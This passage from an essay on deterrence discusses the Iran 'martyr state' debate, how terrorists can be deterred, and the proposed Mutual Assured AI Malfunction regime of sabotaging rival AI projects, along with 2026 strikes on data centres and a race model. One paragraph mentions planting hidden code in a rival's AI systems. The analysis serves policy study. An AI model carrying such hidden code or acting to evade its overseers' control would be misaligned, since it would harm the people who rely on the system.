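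This amounts to a claim that λ is negative. Lewis drew his evidence mainly from Iranian speeches, articles and schoolbooks. He also suggested that Iran might attack on 22 August, the date by which President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had promised an answer about the nuclear programme. That year, it coincided with the night when many Muslims commemorate Muhammad's journey to heaven. Lewis called an attack far from certain but thought it wise to bear the possibility in mind. No attack came that day, but this proves little because Iran had no nuclear weapon to use.

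Critics call this the "martyr state" view. The American Conservative describes it as the belief that Iran's leaders hold an end-times faith strong enough to override their desire for self-preservation. In *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009), the security analyst Andrew Grotto found that people had repeated the idea until it passed for common knowledge. Lewis wrote about Ahmadinejad, but Grotto also notes that Iran's constitution gave the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the final say on foreign policy.

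Grotto reported a more moderate version of the fear from Israel's ambassador to the United States, who said some Israeli experts believed that Iran's leaders might sacrifice half of all Iranians to eradicate Israel. Such leaders would be fanatical actors who put an enormous value on B, but they would not be omnicidal. A threat to the other half of the population, or to the leaders themselves, might still restrain them.

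Scoblete's *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (2013) repeated Grotto's boldest claim, that no government in history had knowingly pursued a policy that would directly cause its own destruction. This is probably close to true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Castro was ready to see Cuba destroyed, although he did not have the authority to fire the missiles. The claim also does not cover governments that take a gamble and destroy themselves by accident.

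In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (2012) went much further than Grotto, arguing that a nuclear-armed Iran would make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel. He thought Iranian policy was made by "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive like any other leaders. As evidence, he noted that in early 2012 they had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, but did not try to, even after the European Union announced an embargo on Iranian oil. Waltz concluded that they feared a devastating American response.

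He also wrote that Maoist China became much less aggressive after it acquired the bomb in 1964, and that India and Pakistan became more cautious after acquiring theirs. These examples somewhat weaken the argument that extreme rhetoric proves extreme intentions, given what Mao had said in Moscow in 1957. But there have been only about ten nuclear-armed states, and a single exception could be catastrophic.

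Both sides drew on the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. Tabatabai, in *How Does Religion Really Influence Iranian Nuclear Policy?*, traces the image of a government driven by martyrdom to that war but rejects that image as a guide to how Iran makes decisions. Eisenstadt (2026), in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran*, argues that the war left Iran's leaders so traumatised that avoiding another major conventional war became an "all-consuming preoccupation". They preferred to act through allied militias, in small steps and at a distance. They fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April and October 2024, but stood down afterwards. On this account, Iran's rulers encouraged the martyrdom image because it frightened people.

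### Iran's conduct in 2025 and 2026

From late 2023, Iran was in a widening regional conflict and could produce material for a bomb quickly. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, an article published in June 2026, describes how Tehran sought leverage from this position by taking visible steps to improve its ability to make weapons-grade uranium. Brewer (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril*, says this was probably the time for Iran to build a weapon, or threaten to, if there ever was one. By the end, Iran's survival may have been at stake. But building a bomb could have provoked the attack it was meant to prevent. Iran did not produce one, which is how a government afraid of punishment would behave.

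In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and missile programmes for twelve days, and the United States struck three nuclear sites near the end. Eisenstadt notes that many commentators had predicted massive retaliation and a regional war, and that neither followed. He concludes that the United States should threaten things Iran's rulers value, such as missile bases and factories, and not rely too much on missile defence, because defences let Iran choose how much to risk and stake only weapons it considers expendable. If he is right, punishment had more effect on Iran than denial did, which suggests that its leaders knew they had a great deal to lose.

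Small Wars Journal (2025) read the same war differently. It argued that Iran's leaders see suffering as proof that the West is hostile and that only self-reliance can keep them safe. They were still refusing to give up uranium enrichment or accept inspections beyond what they thought tolerable. On this reading, each attack raises B, the value of having a bomb. Waltz had made the same point about economic sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, since Iran's leaders could be too frightened to widen a war and also more determined to get a weapon that would prevent the next one.

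Eisenstadt also warned in February 2026 that Iran's leaders might lash out without restraint if they concluded that their survival was in immediate danger. Later that month, the United States and Israel attacked again, and their opening strikes killed Khamenei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026).

This time Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and fired thousands of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Shuker and Milburn (2026) in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*. They argue that Iran had planned this. Since 2005 it had prepared a decentralised command that could keep fighting after its leaders were dead, so that it could survive long enough to make the war too expensive for its enemies. American planners had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait.

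Waltz's premise may still hold, even though his best example no longer does. In 2012 Iran's leaders could expect to stay safe by leaving the strait open. In 2026 they were already under attack, so leaving it open would have gained them little. Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst, writes in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* that the surviving leaders probably see themselves as "dead men walking". Bucy thinks they believe that they have little to gain from being cautious, and that their only chance is to hurt the United States and its partners so badly that they stop attacking, even if this brings the regime close to destruction.

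This is a gambler's reasoning, like that of the leader in the earlier calculation who thinks he may be killed whatever he does. Bucy partly supports Lewis's side, since he thinks the attack looked like the end of days to true believers in the inner circle. He also admits that working out what Iran's leaders think is often "more art than science". But the motive he describes is survival, and Iran's diplomacy fits that too. Its leaders had an excellent opportunity for martyrdom in 2026, but they bargained, and in June their government signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire broke down in July.

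The war suggests that threatening a leader's life and killing him can have very different effects, though it did not test nuclear deterrence because Iran still had no bomb. Bucy thinks the strikes moved power towards military hardliners and removed Khamenei's caution. Decades of evidence about how Khamenei weighed risks may be a poor guide to how his successors will.

### What terrorists have to lose

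After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked for a study of what al-Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could put it at risk. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Davis and Jenkins (2002) concluded that deterrence alone was too narrow a concept. They preferred the broader concept of influence, which ranged from winning people over, through persuasion and threats, to crushing one group as a warning to others.

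Davis and Jenkins separated terrorists who want action for its own sake from those with practical political aims. They placed Osama bin Laden and his top lieutenants in the first category, whose members would find new objectives if they ever achieved their old ones. Davis and Jenkins thought governments generally had to destroy such groups. Terrorists with political aims might stop once they got enough of what they wanted, so governments could combine force with inducements.

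But al-Qaeda also depended on financiers, suppliers, recruiters, friendly governments and sympathetic populations, each with its own version of the inequality. Bin Laden may have had nothing an outsider could usefully threaten, but a rich man who quietly sent him money had a comfortable life to lose. Davis and Jenkins proposed threatening financiers with poverty, prison and dishonour, and state supporters with sanctions and military strikes. They thought such measures were fairly easy to list but much harder to carry out, since many depended on decisions by governments such as Saudi Arabia's and Egypt's.

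Even people willing to die care whether they succeed. Davis and Jenkins write that hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, and that dying in a failed mission appeals to them much less than dying in a spectacular one. Deterrence by denial relies on this aversion to failure and works through π. Trager and Zagorcheva note that the terrorists who bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 chose them partly because they were easier targets than better-guarded American buildings in the Middle East. Stronger security at those buildings influenced the choice of target but did not prevent an attack elsewhere.

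Trager and Zagorcheva add that an attack is a process, and that threats work best early on, when success is still a distant prospect. Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, began planning and recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996. If an attack is worth 100 to a plotter but has only a 0.1 chance of success, its expected value is 10. If he has 50 to lose, a 0.3 chance of punishment is an expected loss of 15, so he would give up. He would go ahead despite the same risk on the morning of an attack he was sure would succeed. But plots are also hardest to detect in their early stages.

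Trager and Zagorcheva recommend deterring the people at the centre of terrorist groups by threatening the cause itself. A militant who values his cause above his life still has something he would hate to lose. Most groups on the American list of terrorist organisations care mainly about a local conflict, and a powerful state can often tip that conflict against them. The state can offer to stay out of the conflict as long as the group does not attack it or help more dangerous organisations.

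Deterrence requires at least one outcome that both sides prefer to all-out conflict. If their preferences are exactly opposed, there is nothing to trade, and Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is then impossible. They think this is true of few groups and, from the American point of view, only of parts of al-Qaeda. They also warn that such a group may pause its attacks while it prepares a larger one, which a government could mistake for successful deterrence.

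### Bargains in Lebanon and the Philippines

In 1996 Israel tried to break Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, with a bombing campaign that drove 400,000 people from their homes, but hundreds of rockets continued to land in northern Israel throughout. The United States then brokered an agreement that did reduce the violence. Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva count the outcome as partial deterrence of a highly motivated group.

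They wrote that the agreement still appeared to be working. In July 2006, a few months after their article came out, Hezbollah raided across the border and seized two Israeli soldiers, and Israel went to war in Lebanon. Limiting the violence for ten years was an achievement, but a bargain of this kind depends on both sides continuing to prefer it.

Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel movement seeking self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. It had opened its main camp to foreign fighters at bin Laden's request. The Philippine army captured that camp in 2000, but the MILF fought on, which suggests that force alone would not change its mind.

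After September 2001, the Philippine and American governments threatened the political prospects of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF). They said they might put the MILF on the American terrorist list, which would restrict its fundraising, and later threatened to withhold $30 million in aid from its region. In November 2002, the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about kidnap gangs and about Abu Sayyaf, a smaller militant group.

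The United States and the Philippines used force against Abu Sayyaf instead. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers hunted the group on Basilan island. They killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived and two of three hostages died. The group then moved to another island and resumed its bombings.

The contrast supports Trager and Zagorcheva, but not very strongly, because the two groups were of different kinds. They describe Abu Sayyaf as mainly interested in ransom money, while the MILF had been in on-and-off peace talks for years. American officials were also still telling the MILF to cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah in October 2003, nearly a year after its promise. The case is decent evidence that a committed armed movement will give up some of its allies to protect its cause. We can infer little from it about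 a movement whose cause is mass death, because no government could offer to accommodate even part of that aim.

### Lone attackers and untraceable attacks

These arguments mostly concern terrorist organisations. Trager and Zagorcheva assume that a large attack needs a system of people in different roles, and much of the leverage over such a system comes from its less committed members. A person acting alone with his own savings has no financier or state sponsor. He may have little to lose except his life, which he may already have decided to give up. A government also cannot bargain with him, since it usually does not know he exists.

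An attacker who is willing to accept mass death may still fear failure, so defenses that make an attack likely to fail can help deter him. He may also need supplies from someone who is afraid of prison. Even Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, allegedly relied on another man for chemicals. Waltz's argument does not apply to a lone attacker, because it assumes that rulers want to keep their country and their power.

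An attack that nobody can trace can undo deterrence even among people who mind mass death. If the leader from the earlier example, who counts every death and has 200 of his own to lose, thinks there is only a 0.05 chance that anyone will identify him, he expects to lose 0.05 × 1,200 = 60, and an attack worth 100 becomes attractive.

Waltz thought a state was unlikely to give terrorists a nuclear weapon. It would run a high risk of discovery, he argued, because the United States was getting better at identifying the source of nuclear material, and it would be handing an expensive weapon to people it could not control. Both arguments are reasonable for a bomb, which needs material that few states can make, but they are less reassuring for biological weapons. Someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI took almost seven years to identify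 the man it held responsible, a government scientist who killed himself before any trial.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state can deter terrorists even if they have no "return address", because it can damage a group's cause without finding its members, for example by sending aid to the government the group is fighting. But the state still has to know which group to blame. Their plan for deterring many groups at once has the same requirement. In that plan, the state promises to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. This gives each group a reason to be a little less violent than the others, but only if it expects to be blamed for its own attacks.

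Davis and Jenkins argued that the United States should act on weaker evidence. They wanted it to announce that it would punish any state or group that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and that it would make some assumptions about who was responsible. This might well persuade governments to search harder for terrorists on their territory. But a government that expects to be blamed for other people's attacks also gains less by staying out of them.

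Davis and Jenkins also proposed that the United States encourage people in the Middle East to talk about what would happen there if terrorists released a disease such as smallpox in America. Travellers would carry it across borders, and it would kill huge numbers of people in countries with poor medical services. The proposal, which divided their own research team, does not depend on identifying anyone. They thought it could deter many of al-Qaeda's supporters, and perhaps some of its leaders, because they almost certainly cared about their own families and peoples. The warning can deter only if λ is positive, and it would give an omnicidal actor a reason to go ahead.

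## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project and back that threat with the threat of war. A fanatical government could ignore the threat of war, but it could still lose its data centres to sabotage.

### How MAIM works

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a rival got close to superintelligence, a government would threaten to sabotage the project and would carry out the threat if necessary. It would do this whether it feared being dominated or feared that the rival would lose control of the system. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to start. Because each side can sabotage the other, neither should make a bid for dominance.

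They think large AI projects are already vulnerable to this kind of attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years. On this view, a basic form of MAIM needs no treaty, although agreements would make it safer.

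The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, which may hit targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the saboteur find out whether a mild attack is enough.

Governments also need some idea of what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. However, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) questions how well outsiders could follow a rival's progress.

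Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Rivals would discuss in advance which projects they would regard as threatening and how their responses would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let inspectors in. They would also avoid fortifying their data centres too heavily, because a government that cannot damage a rival's project with a limited attack may feel driven to attempt a much bigger one.

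MAIM needs governments that would rather share power than risk destruction, and it needs them much more at higher levels of escalation than at lower ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets the condition that dangerous AI must stay with "rational actors", which does not quite match this requirement.

### Which rungs depend on fear

Espionage does not damage a project, and it may reassure a government by showing that its rival is further behind than feared.

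Covert sabotage can prevent a rival from completing an AI project. The expectation of sabotage may also deter the rival from trying, because the project seems likely to fail; this is deterrence by denial. Neither effect depends on the rival fearing mass death. A leader willing to lose ten cities still cannot use a model that saboteurs have ruined, or train one on broken machines.

Hidden code is a partial exception. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that China might plant it in American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust its own AI for military purposes. That would worry a cautious government, but a gambling actor might use the system anyway, and an omnicidal actor would have little reason to care whether they could control it.

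Open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres also remove computing power, so they can hold back even an owner who fears nothing. The implied threat that worse may follow, however, only influences an owner who cares about the consequences.

Wider hostilities work almost entirely as punishment. Bombing a naval base doesn't slow the training of an AI model, so it influences only leaders who care about what they are losing or fear what the attacker will do next.

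MAIM would therefore be fairly robust against fanatics if the lower rungs were enough to stop a project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that they are. He wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware varies, and different companies run it, so one attack is unlikely to disable all of it.

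Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects have continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He admits the sample is small, and the outcome of an exercise presumably depends heavily on how effective its organisers assume sabotage to be. On the other side, Delaney says that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to destroy. Even a country that could protect it would spend time and money doing so, and its rival might catch up meanwhile.

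How much a delay helps depends on what the saboteur fears. A government afraid of coming second may need only a few months to catch up. A government afraid that its rival will lose control of an AI system benefits from a delay only if somebody uses the time to make the system safer. If the rival is a patient fanatic, he will rebuild, so the saboteur has to keep finding and wrecking his projects for as long as the fanatic stays in power.

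Abecassis concludes that delay is too weak a threat when the prize might be world domination. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment, which he considers much more likely to escalate. He would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, where violations are easier to see and stop.

### Whether sabotage is worse than stopping

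Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that halting a project would have "essentially the same" result for a state as suffering a sabotage attack, since it loses the programme either way. A government facing such an attack may as well try to finish the project.

If a government values dominance at 1,000 and thinks saboteurs have a 95% chance of stopping it, trying is still worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. It will give up only if it would lose more than 50 by trying, whether through wasted money or further punishment. So the objection applies to ordinary governments, and more strongly to fanatics, who value winning more and may mind the punishment less.

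Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a rival that was pursuing superintelligence at all costs. If other states reserved their most severe sabotage for the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, the rival might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research. And if it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

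Having to protect its project from sabotage would slow down any rival, fanatical or not. It is less clear that threats would steer a fanatical rival towards safer methods, because a leader who accepts a high risk of losing control of the AI would worry only about the sabotage itself. Hendrycks and Khoja do not spell out what would come next if a project survived repeated sabotage, but few options would remain except war.

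They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. This is probably right about most governments, including the Soviet and Chinese governments of the Cold War. But a fanatical government might continue anyway, which is what makes it dangerous.

### Governments too dangerous to sabotage

A saboteur has to consider how the target will respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, consider this the biggest weakness in MAIM's threats. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney even suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, while fortifying its AI projects and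 hiding their progress, though they acknowledge that this would be risky.

Their other objections come from comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, and its victim usually knows who launched it and has weapons left to retaliate with. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, an AI-assisted attack may be hard to trace, and nobody knows how reliably sabotage would work.

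Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. They write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" because states would disrupt a threatening project before it could harm them, much as the United States has tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur's identity also doesn't matter much, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who will carry it out.

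The reply deals well with the objections about tracing attacks and keeping weapons in reserve, but less well with the point about the saboteur's own fear. Although the saboteur does not need to retaliate, he must still believe that the target won't retaliate, or at least won't use nuclear weapons. Iran is an imperfect precedent because it had no nuclear weapons.

A government that seems indifferent to mass death could deter a rival from sabotaging its AI project. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader counts domination by a rival as a loss of 60 and nuclear war as a loss of 100. Sabotaging the rival's project would cut the chance of domination from 0.5 to 0.2, which reduces his expected loss by 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the rival is cautious, and he sees a 0.05 chance that it will start a nuclear war in response, the expected loss from war is 5 and sabotage looks worthwhile. If the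 rival seems ready to retaliate whatever the consequences, and he puts the chance at 0.4, the expected loss from war is 40 and he leaves the project alone.

The protection has limits. A leader may dread domination by fanatics more than domination by an ordinary rival. If he counts it as a loss of 150, which is worse than nuclear war, sabotage is worth 0.3 × 150 = 45 and he goes ahead after all. Covert sabotage is also safer for him than a missile strike, because the target may take it for an accident or not know whom to blame. But a regime that will retaliate whatever the consequences might also retaliate on suspicion.

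Only a government with nuclear weapons, or something comparable, can gain much protection this way. A fanatical government without them is a tempting target, because its rivals fear what it would do with superintelligence and have less to fear from attacking it. The United States and China currently lead in AI, and neither government looks indifferent to its own destruction. North Korea has nuclear weapons but is far behind in AI. That could change if a fanatical government stole a leading model, or if fanatics took power in a country that already had one.

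Even a government that would not accept mass death has a reason to pretend it would, because the pretence could deter rivals from sabotaging its AI project. Mao may have been bluffing when he spoke calmly about losing half of humanity, and a leader with a vulnerable AI project could gain from similar talk. If his rivals wrongly assumed he was bluffing, their sabotage could start a nuclear war, but if they believed a bluff, they would leave alone a project they could have stopped.

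### Governments that might attack anyway

The country threatening sabotage may also be willing to risk nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall et al. think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was letting its rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. A leader who expected to lose his country's independence within months might take a bigger risk than the United States did in 1962.

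In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what pushes states towards preventive war, meaning an attack now to avoid a worse position later. They judge the overall probability of such a war over AI to be low. They also think a state with a monopoly on human-level AI would be somewhat more likely to attack to preserve it than a state without one would be to attack to stop another state from gaining one.

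If they are right, some of the danger may come from the leader attacking laggards, rather than from a frightened laggard attacking the leader, as MAIM describes. The leader has more to protect, and its AI may make an attack less risky. A fanatical government with a monopoly would be especially worrying, because it might see each rival project as both a threat and an obstacle to its cause.

### How likely is MAIM to work?

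Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Multiplying the three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that all of this would happen.

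China might not expect such a defeat, because many influential people there seem sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. China might also hold back because it feared escalation or expected to catch up by stealing American models. Delaney thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

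Changing the inputs shows what a more reckless government would do to the result. The changed figures below are illustrations and not Delaney's estimates.

| | China expects to lose its power | China sabotages | The US backs down | Sabotage, and the US backs down | Sabotage, and the US does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% | 17% |
| The US is much less willing to back down | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 34% |
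| China is readier to escalate | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 38% | 25% |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13% | 50% |

If the leading state will hardly ever back down, the chance that MAIM works falls from 25% to about 8%. If instead the saboteur is more willing to escalate, the chance rises to about 38%. But a saboteur who cares less about war is also more likely to attack a state that refuses to give way, as the last column shows. With two reckless governments, an attack is the most likely outcome, at about 50%. Some of those cases might end with the United States carrying on behind better defences, and others might end in war.

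Delaney points out that the probabilities affect one another, because China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose a stubborn American government frightens China enough to halve the chance of sabotage, from 0.6 to 0.3. The chance that MAIM works then falls to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2, about 4%, and the chance of sabotage without surrender drops from 34% back to 17%. A reputation for recklessness can therefore give the stubborn government both the safer position and the faster AI project.

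MAIM can delay an AI project even if no one backs down. By Delaney's definition, the sabotage itself causes a delay of at least six months, so his figures imply a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of that delay even if the United States is entirely unafraid. Delaney thinks that whether such a delay is worth the risk of war depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and on whether people could learn to control superintelligence without a long pause. He thinks reasonable people can disagree widely about both.

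### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Physical attacks on large commercial data centres were hypothetical when Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

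Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf came just after the American and Israeli assault that killed Khamenei. They disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the physical damage included water damage from the fire-suppression systems. It also reports that AWS said in September it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or copies.

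Iranian state media claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data center in Bahrain. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) notes that Amazon had moved its operations out in early April, so the strike would have achieved little even if the claim was true.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating. The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia will find hard to replace. Days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russia's AI development but to have almost no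 effect on the global AI race, because Russia is already years behind.

These attacks were not examples of MAIM, because Iran and Ukraine were each already at war and neither appears to have been trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses AWS to run a version of the AI model Claude, but the military has not disclosed whether the March attacks affected its work.

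The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. More than six months after the March strikes, damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). But the attacks also fit Abecassis's view that sabotage mostly causes delay, since most of Amazon's customers moved their work to other regions. A government training a large model might find it harder to move, because it needs many advanced chips in one place.

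The strikes may also have discouraged some building. Officials had announced OpenAI as the first tenant of a huge complex planned for Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease, and the Emirates were reportedly reconsidering the plan. Companies and their insurers respond to this kind of risk because they want to avoid losing money. A government that saw building superintelligence as a sacred duty would probably go ahead anyway, perhaps underground.

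Ukraine's strikes also show that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, since Russia has thousands of them and Ukraine still hit its supercomputers. But the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, so one more strike added little to the danger. The same strike by a government at peace with a nuclear-armed rival would be a much bigger escalation. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

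### Protecting data centres instead

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make AI infrastructure hard to destroy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first, at a moment neither can clearly identify. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

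Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. They would also disperse, conceal and defend their data centres, and prepare society for AI-related disasters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over an all-out race.

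The disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is partly about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. Governments would then have less reason to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already be in its early stages, given how much AI engineering relies on AI coding agents, but that reliance does not show how fast the later stages would go.

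Dispersing and defending data centres is a sound protection against fanatical saboteurs, because it would help the centres survive an attack whatever the attacker felt about death. A promise not to attack could also calm a gambling government that was racing mainly because it feared domination. But these measures would make a fanatical government's own AI project harder to stop, and its leaders could accept the promise without slowing down. Hendrycks and Khoja want to leave data centres exposed for this reason, even though that also exposes the projects of careful governments.

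## Why leaders who fear catastrophe may race anyway

A race to superintelligence could end in disaster even if nobody in it wanted mass death or was indifferent to it. Two governments that both dread losing control of AI may still rush, because each believes the other will go ahead if it holds back, and that a catastrophe in the other country would reach it anyway. Two recent models of such a race give very different results on whether fear can slow it, and therefore on how much harm an indifferent leader would add.

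### A catastrophe that strikes both players

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which the finance researcher David Tan first circulated in December 2025 and revised the following May, sets out the more pessimistic model. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system proves safe, which has probability π. If it proves unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing even from a safe system, because the winner would soon dominate it economically and militarily. (In the earlier deterrence calculation, π was the chance that an attack succeeds and D was a number of deaths.)

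If the loser gets nothing at all, the players can expect:

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

A player who thinks the other is about to deploy will go first if that gives him a higher payoff than waiting. The risk of catastrophe lowers his payoff by (1 − π)D whether he goes first or waits, so it drops out of the comparison. He deploys whenever V is above I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

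Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe (π = 0.5), and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each player. Deploying first is then better than letting the other player deploy if the prize is worth more than the threshold of 10/0.5 = 20. If the prize is worth 100, a player who deploys can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460. He deploys first because he expects −500 if the other player does. If neither deployed, each would get 0.

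Deployment judged on its own would be worth the risk only if the prize exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 1,020. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys even though he expects it to harm him, because he expects waiting to harm him more. A worse catastrophe widens the region without making anyone more careful. For example, if the harm from the catastrophe were 2,000, the upper threshold would rise to 2,020 while the lower one stayed at 20.

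Delay has some value in the model because the chance of a safe system rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Both players would gain if both waited, but neither can get that benefit by waiting alone.

### Indifference in a nuclear standoff and in an AI race

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a government that does not strike first can normally expect to survive. Waiting is then worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe comes only with attacking. If π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, a government attacks only if the prize is above

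V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With the same numbers, V* is 1,020 for a government that fears the disaster. For an actor who is indifferent to it, D is 0 and V* falls to 20, so he would start a nuclear war for a prize about a fiftieth as large.

In the AI race, the threshold is 20 for both leaders. Indifference to catastrophe destroys nuclear restraint in this model but does not affect the AI race, because fear was not restraining anyone in that race.

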